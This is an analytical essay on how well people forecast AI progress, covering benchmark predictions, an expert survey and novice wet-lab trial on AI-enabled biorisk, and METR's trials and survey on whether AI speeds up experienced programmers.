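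| Benchmark | Share of the actual gain that people forecast | Original forecast | Forecast corrected with OSWorld's ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 94% | 1.1 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 177% | 88% | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 57% | 62% | 71.6% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 98% | 40% | 53.5% | 40.7% |

Only the forecast for Cybench improves. The reverse correction, adjusting the OSWorld forecast with Cybench's 57%, gives about 86%, slightly further from 72.6% than the original forecast of 60%.

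The correction fails because people were wrong about different things. Those who gave low forecasts for OSWorld tended to think it required visual skills that language models lacked, but a program can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. That mistake has no bearing on how quickly AI learns mathematics. The ratio also depends on everything that happened during the year, such as which models companies released and when. It would equal the weight in the anchoring model only if the outcome were exactly what people's other evidence had supported.

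News can shift forecasts on a single question from too low to too high. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before o3's announcement and about 10% too high after it. Scaling up the later forecasts to correct for the earlier error would have made them less accurate.

The ratio is also less solid than its three decimal places suggest, and the same lesson from OSWorld can produce different corrected forecasts for FrontierMath. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the outcome for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%. The earlier figure gives a corrected forecast of 46.7%. If we keep the later figure but start FrontierMath from 24%, since many people answered after o3, we get 45.7%. If we start from 2% but measure growth proportionally instead of in percentage points, we get about 76%.

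Forecasters also learn. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. Scaling up his later forecasts to offset his earlier errors would therefore correct them twice. Justifying such a correction would require a long series of similar questions on which the same group kept making errors of similar size. Five benchmarks in one year are far too few, and their ratios, which range from 57% to 177%, vary too much.

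### A virology test, five years early

A benchmark forecast can be checked against a score on a set date, but the more important answers in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) were conditional. For this study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

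The experts then supposed that by early 2026 AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Given this, the median estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the experts answered.

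The experts were wrong about the date by more than five years, but that doesn't make the 1.5% wrong. If I say that it probably won't rain on Saturday, and that the match will be off if it does, rain on Saturday refutes only the first statement. The 1.5% is now the better guide to what these experts thought about a world with such an AI, because the 0.3% came from people who mostly expected to be living in a world without one.

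The early arrival could still affect the conditional estimate indirectly, because it fits two explanations with different implications. AI may be better at biology than the experts had realised, in which case the 1.5% may stand. Or the test may be easier for a language model than it looks, so that passing it is weaker evidence that the model could help someone make a virus. The experts would then have been imagining a more dangerous system than the one that passed, and 1.5% would be too high.

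Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens won't help much either. A year without one is 99.7% likely if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%. Even 57 years in a row without an epidemic would be only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers can more easily test whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work, which is one step in the chain. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for several tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025, some of them without their biological safeguards.

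Before the results came out, 77 people forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the medians:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

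This time the forecasts were too high, and the virologists' were the highest. The virologists overestimated even the novices who had no AI, so part of their error wasn't about AI. Perhaps people who have grown cells for 20 years forget how often beginners' cells die. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

The actual percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, but it does count against the forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes. The trial also makes the second explanation of the virology result more plausible. By summer 2025, at least one model could match leading virologists on a written test, but models of that period gave novices no measurable help with three basic tasks.

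That is some reason to lower the 1.5%, but not a decisive one. A trained biologist who wanted to cause harm might get more help from the same model than a novice would, and later models may be more useful. In the survey about 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which OpenAI did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the rating is a company's judgement about its own models, while the trial counted completed experiments.

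Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also agreed more with each other, but by then they had also seen each other's forecasts, so Parry and colleagues can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of seeing those forecasts.

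### Slower, and convinced of the opposite

The forecasts about novices were predictions of other people's experience with AI. Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether people predict their own experience more accurately. The participants were 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared the times with several predictions:

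| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmers afterwards believed it had taken about 48. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

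The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But they misjudged how the tool affected their time. This is hard to notice because a programmer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may feel like less time.

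After months of use, their estimate had moved only four of the 43 percentage points between their first answer of 24% less and the measured 19% more. If their considered answer had been the only evidence, it would have seemed to confirm the first.

Becker and colleagues found signs that several features of the work contributed to the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Inexperience with the tool is a weaker explanation than critics have assumed, because although more than half of the programmers hadn't used Cursor before, those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warn that their results don't show that AI slows programmers on smaller or less familiar projects.

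### The experiment that people wouldn't join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new programmers. METR (2026) estimates that this time AI reduced the original group's time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new group, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change.

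METR doesn't trust these figures because some programmers avoided working without AI, which is itself a kind of evidence. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part.

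Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest, so it really saves her 25% of her time. If she holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the other seven take six hours with AI instead of seven, and the saving measured in the trial is only 14%.

METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI speeds programmers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before. But the reluctance to work without AI shows only what people believe the tools do for them. Participants in the first trial also believed AI saved them time, and they were wrong. The second trial could have shown whether such beliefs had since become accurate, but the same beliefs made people reluctant to work without AI, which interfered with the trial.

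### Faster at what?

METR then went back to asking people, with more careful questions. In a survey published in May 2026, it asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how AI changed the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

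The gap fits Greenblatt's point about extras that people would never have made without AI. The fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff was closer to METR's figure for speed than to its figures for value. METR also had an AI model read records of seven employees' work with Claude Code and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But among eight pieces of one person's work, those he wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the employees were.

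Asking about value doesn't remove the problem of perception. METR worded two of its value questions so that the answers should roughly agree, but they clearly didn't. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could see public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be true, but only the slowdown comes from a randomised experiment.

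METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR slightly favours the explanation that this made them more accurate. They may also have overreacted to it, or AI may help less with their jobs.

These errors matter for hypothetical systems because experts start from existing ones. A programmer in the first trial who felt a saving of 20% would have said that AI made her 1.25 times as fast, when the measured figure was about 0.84. If she expected the next system to make her twice as fast as the current one did, she would have forecast 2.5, but doubling the measured figure gives 1.7. She could also have expected too small an improvement from the next system, in which case her two errors would partly cancel. Correcting only the second error would then make her forecast less accurate.
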